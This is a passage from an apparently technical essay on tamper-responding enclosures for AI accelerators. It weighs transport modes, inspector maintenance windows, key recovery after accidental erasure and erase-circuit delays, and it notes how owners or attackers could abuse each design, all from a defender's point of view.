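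Two batteries with separate connections would let a technician change one while the other powered the circuit. This would avoid the most dangerous step in changing the batteries of a 4769, when a USB cable is the only source of power. Using batteries from different production runs, as ICANN arranged, would reduce the risk that both have the same defect. But a second battery only delays erasure if a rack stays in storage until both batteries are flat.

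The simplest way to avoid accidental erasure in transit is to ship the hardware without a device key and create one on arrival. IBM rejected this for the 4758, the predecessor of its current HSMs, because an attacker could have altered a card without a key in transit without triggering an erasure. The customer might have lacked the skill to notice, or might have been the attacker. Smith and Weingart (1999) explain that each card instead generated its device key at the factory, as the last step of manufacturing. The card then had to stay within its safe storage temperatures all the way to the customer.

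A less drastic transport mode could keep the device key active but use longer filters on the lid switches and ignore motion. If the normal response also destroys the accelerator, the factory could leave the destruction mechanism disarmed until installation. Cold in a truck might then erase a key but would not ruin the accelerator. But a thief could steal working accelerators in transit, a serious weakness if the enclosure was meant to prevent smuggling. Battery-free covers avoid part of this tradeoff because they have no active sensors to trigger in transit.

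### Authorized maintenance windows

The IBM 4769 has no maintenance role, so users cannot set it to ignore a planned intrusion. Silicon Labs' *Tamper Disable*, by contrast, describes how to temporarily turn off chosen tamper responses on the company's chips, for example so that a technician can open a product that would otherwise destroy its own chip.

The technician first reads the chip's serial number and a random number called a challenge. The holder of the product's command key signs a certificate for that serial number. A second key, named in the certificate, signs the challenge and a list of sensors. The chip checks both signatures, then returns the listed sensors to their default responses until the next power-on or reset. For many inputs, including those a designer might connect to a lid switch, the default is to do nothing.

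An inspectorate could use a similar system for AI enclosures. It could keep the command key in a safe and give a visiting inspector the second key, which would work for only one device. The inspector could turn off the lid switch while leaving the mesh around the chip active. The window closes at the next restart, so the technician would have to close the lid before switching the tray back on.

The permission can remain valid after the repair, however. According to Silicon Labs, the challenge stays the same until somebody tells the chip to generate a new one. An owner who had copied the signed message could use it again after the inspector left, so the inspector should change the challenge before leaving. Even then, someone could have attached a bug inside the enclosure while the permission was in use, and the device would still report itself as untampered.

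### Recovery after an erasure

Some accidental erasures will still happen. Smith and Weingart considered them "arguably inevitable" in many tamper-responding designs and gave cold storage and bungled battery removal as example causes. An HSM's owner can restore the working keys from a backup, onto a new card if necessary. These keys are not evidence that a particular card is untampered, so moving them to different hardware does not create a false record.

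An AI accelerator's device key is used to authenticate the hardware itself. If an owner could restore the key from a backup, an attacker could open the enclosure, alter the accelerator, let the tamper response erase the key and then load the copy. Erasing the key would therefore not stop the altered device from sending other parties valid signatures.

Generating a new key after an erasure avoids the need for a backup, but someone still has to vouch for the device. The 4758 could replace its own device key by signing a certificate for the new key with the old private key. An erasure destroys the old key, so an outside authority has to decide whether the hardware is still trustworthy.

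One option is to return the accelerator to the factory. The manufacturer has the best equipment for examining it and can replace the whole enclosure. In the fleet that loses 100 accelerators a year, a six-week repair would keep about 12 out of service at any time, a small loss for an operator with 100,000. But Smith and Weingart feared that a device somebody had opened, modified and reassembled could fool even trained analysts. They also thought a manufacturer might avoid giving a verdict because it could be liable if it missed an attack. In an agreement between rival states, one side might distrust a factory in the other's territory.

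Another option is witnessed re-enrolment, in which inspectors from more than one party examine the accelerator at the data center, watch it generate a new key, and then sign a certificate for that key. This could take days instead of weeks, and no state would have to rely on another's inspector. But the inspectors would have less equipment than a factory, and trust in the accelerator would rest on their decision instead of on an unbroken record since manufacture. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* distinguishes a device that is secure for its whole life from one that is secure only between resets by local security officers, and re-enrolment would turn an accelerator into the second kind.

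Recertifying accelerators after accidental erasures would also give owners a reason to fake accidents. If false erasures happen independently and average 100 a year, 200 requests in one year would be ten standard deviations above the average and very suspicious. But if whole racks sometimes fail at once, 216 requests in a year would be unremarkable. An owner could then stage a cooling failure to get altered accelerators certified along with those the failure really erased. Reducing failures that affect many accelerators at once would therefore save hardware and make cheating easier to spot.

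Permanently disabling an accelerator after an erasure leaves no recovery procedure to abuse. If an accelerator costs $40,000, scrapping 100 a year costs $4 million, or 0.1% of the fleet's purchase price. That may be cheaper than running an inspection service. If 1% of the fleet were lost each year, the loss would be $40 million a year, and operators would have a much stronger case for re-enrolment. The accelerator itself must stop working, because if it lost only its key and could still run ordinary software, an owner could escape the rules by deliberately triggering the erasure.

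### How long the erase circuit can wait

Petrie and Aarne note that a cover that takes seconds to recalculate its key might be too slow against some attacks, and suggest adding sensors that respond in milliseconds. Silicon Labs puts more weight on avoiding mistakes and recommends destroying a chip only if the loss is acceptable and the system has detected an attack with high confidence. Digi has a setting that turns the system off a chosen time after a tamper event.

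Whether a delay before erasure is safe depends on how long the accident lasts compared with the attack. A short delay works for a knock on a lid switch but not for voltage spikes. An overheated server can stay hot for many minutes, and waiting that long could give an attacker enough time to break in.

Some designs reduce this conflict. Cutting the accelerator's power at a temperature below the erase threshold prevents many accidental erasures from overheating without delaying the erase circuit. Blocking the key immediately and erasing it later gives a computer time to look for a harmless cause, while the accelerator stays off and the mesh can still trigger immediate erasure. Short filters on lid switches also help, as does using sensors whose false alarms have different causes.

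Higher limits, longer timers and self-adjusting thresholds like those in Square's patent mostly exchange false alarms for a higher risk of missing an attack, because they ignore a wider range of readings and an attacker can try to stay within it. Maintenance windows and re-enrolment shift the risk from the circuit to the people who hold the signing keys. This may be a good exchange if several parties have to sign, but if one inspector can sign alone, an attacker could bribe that inspector and open the enclosure without setting off a sensor.
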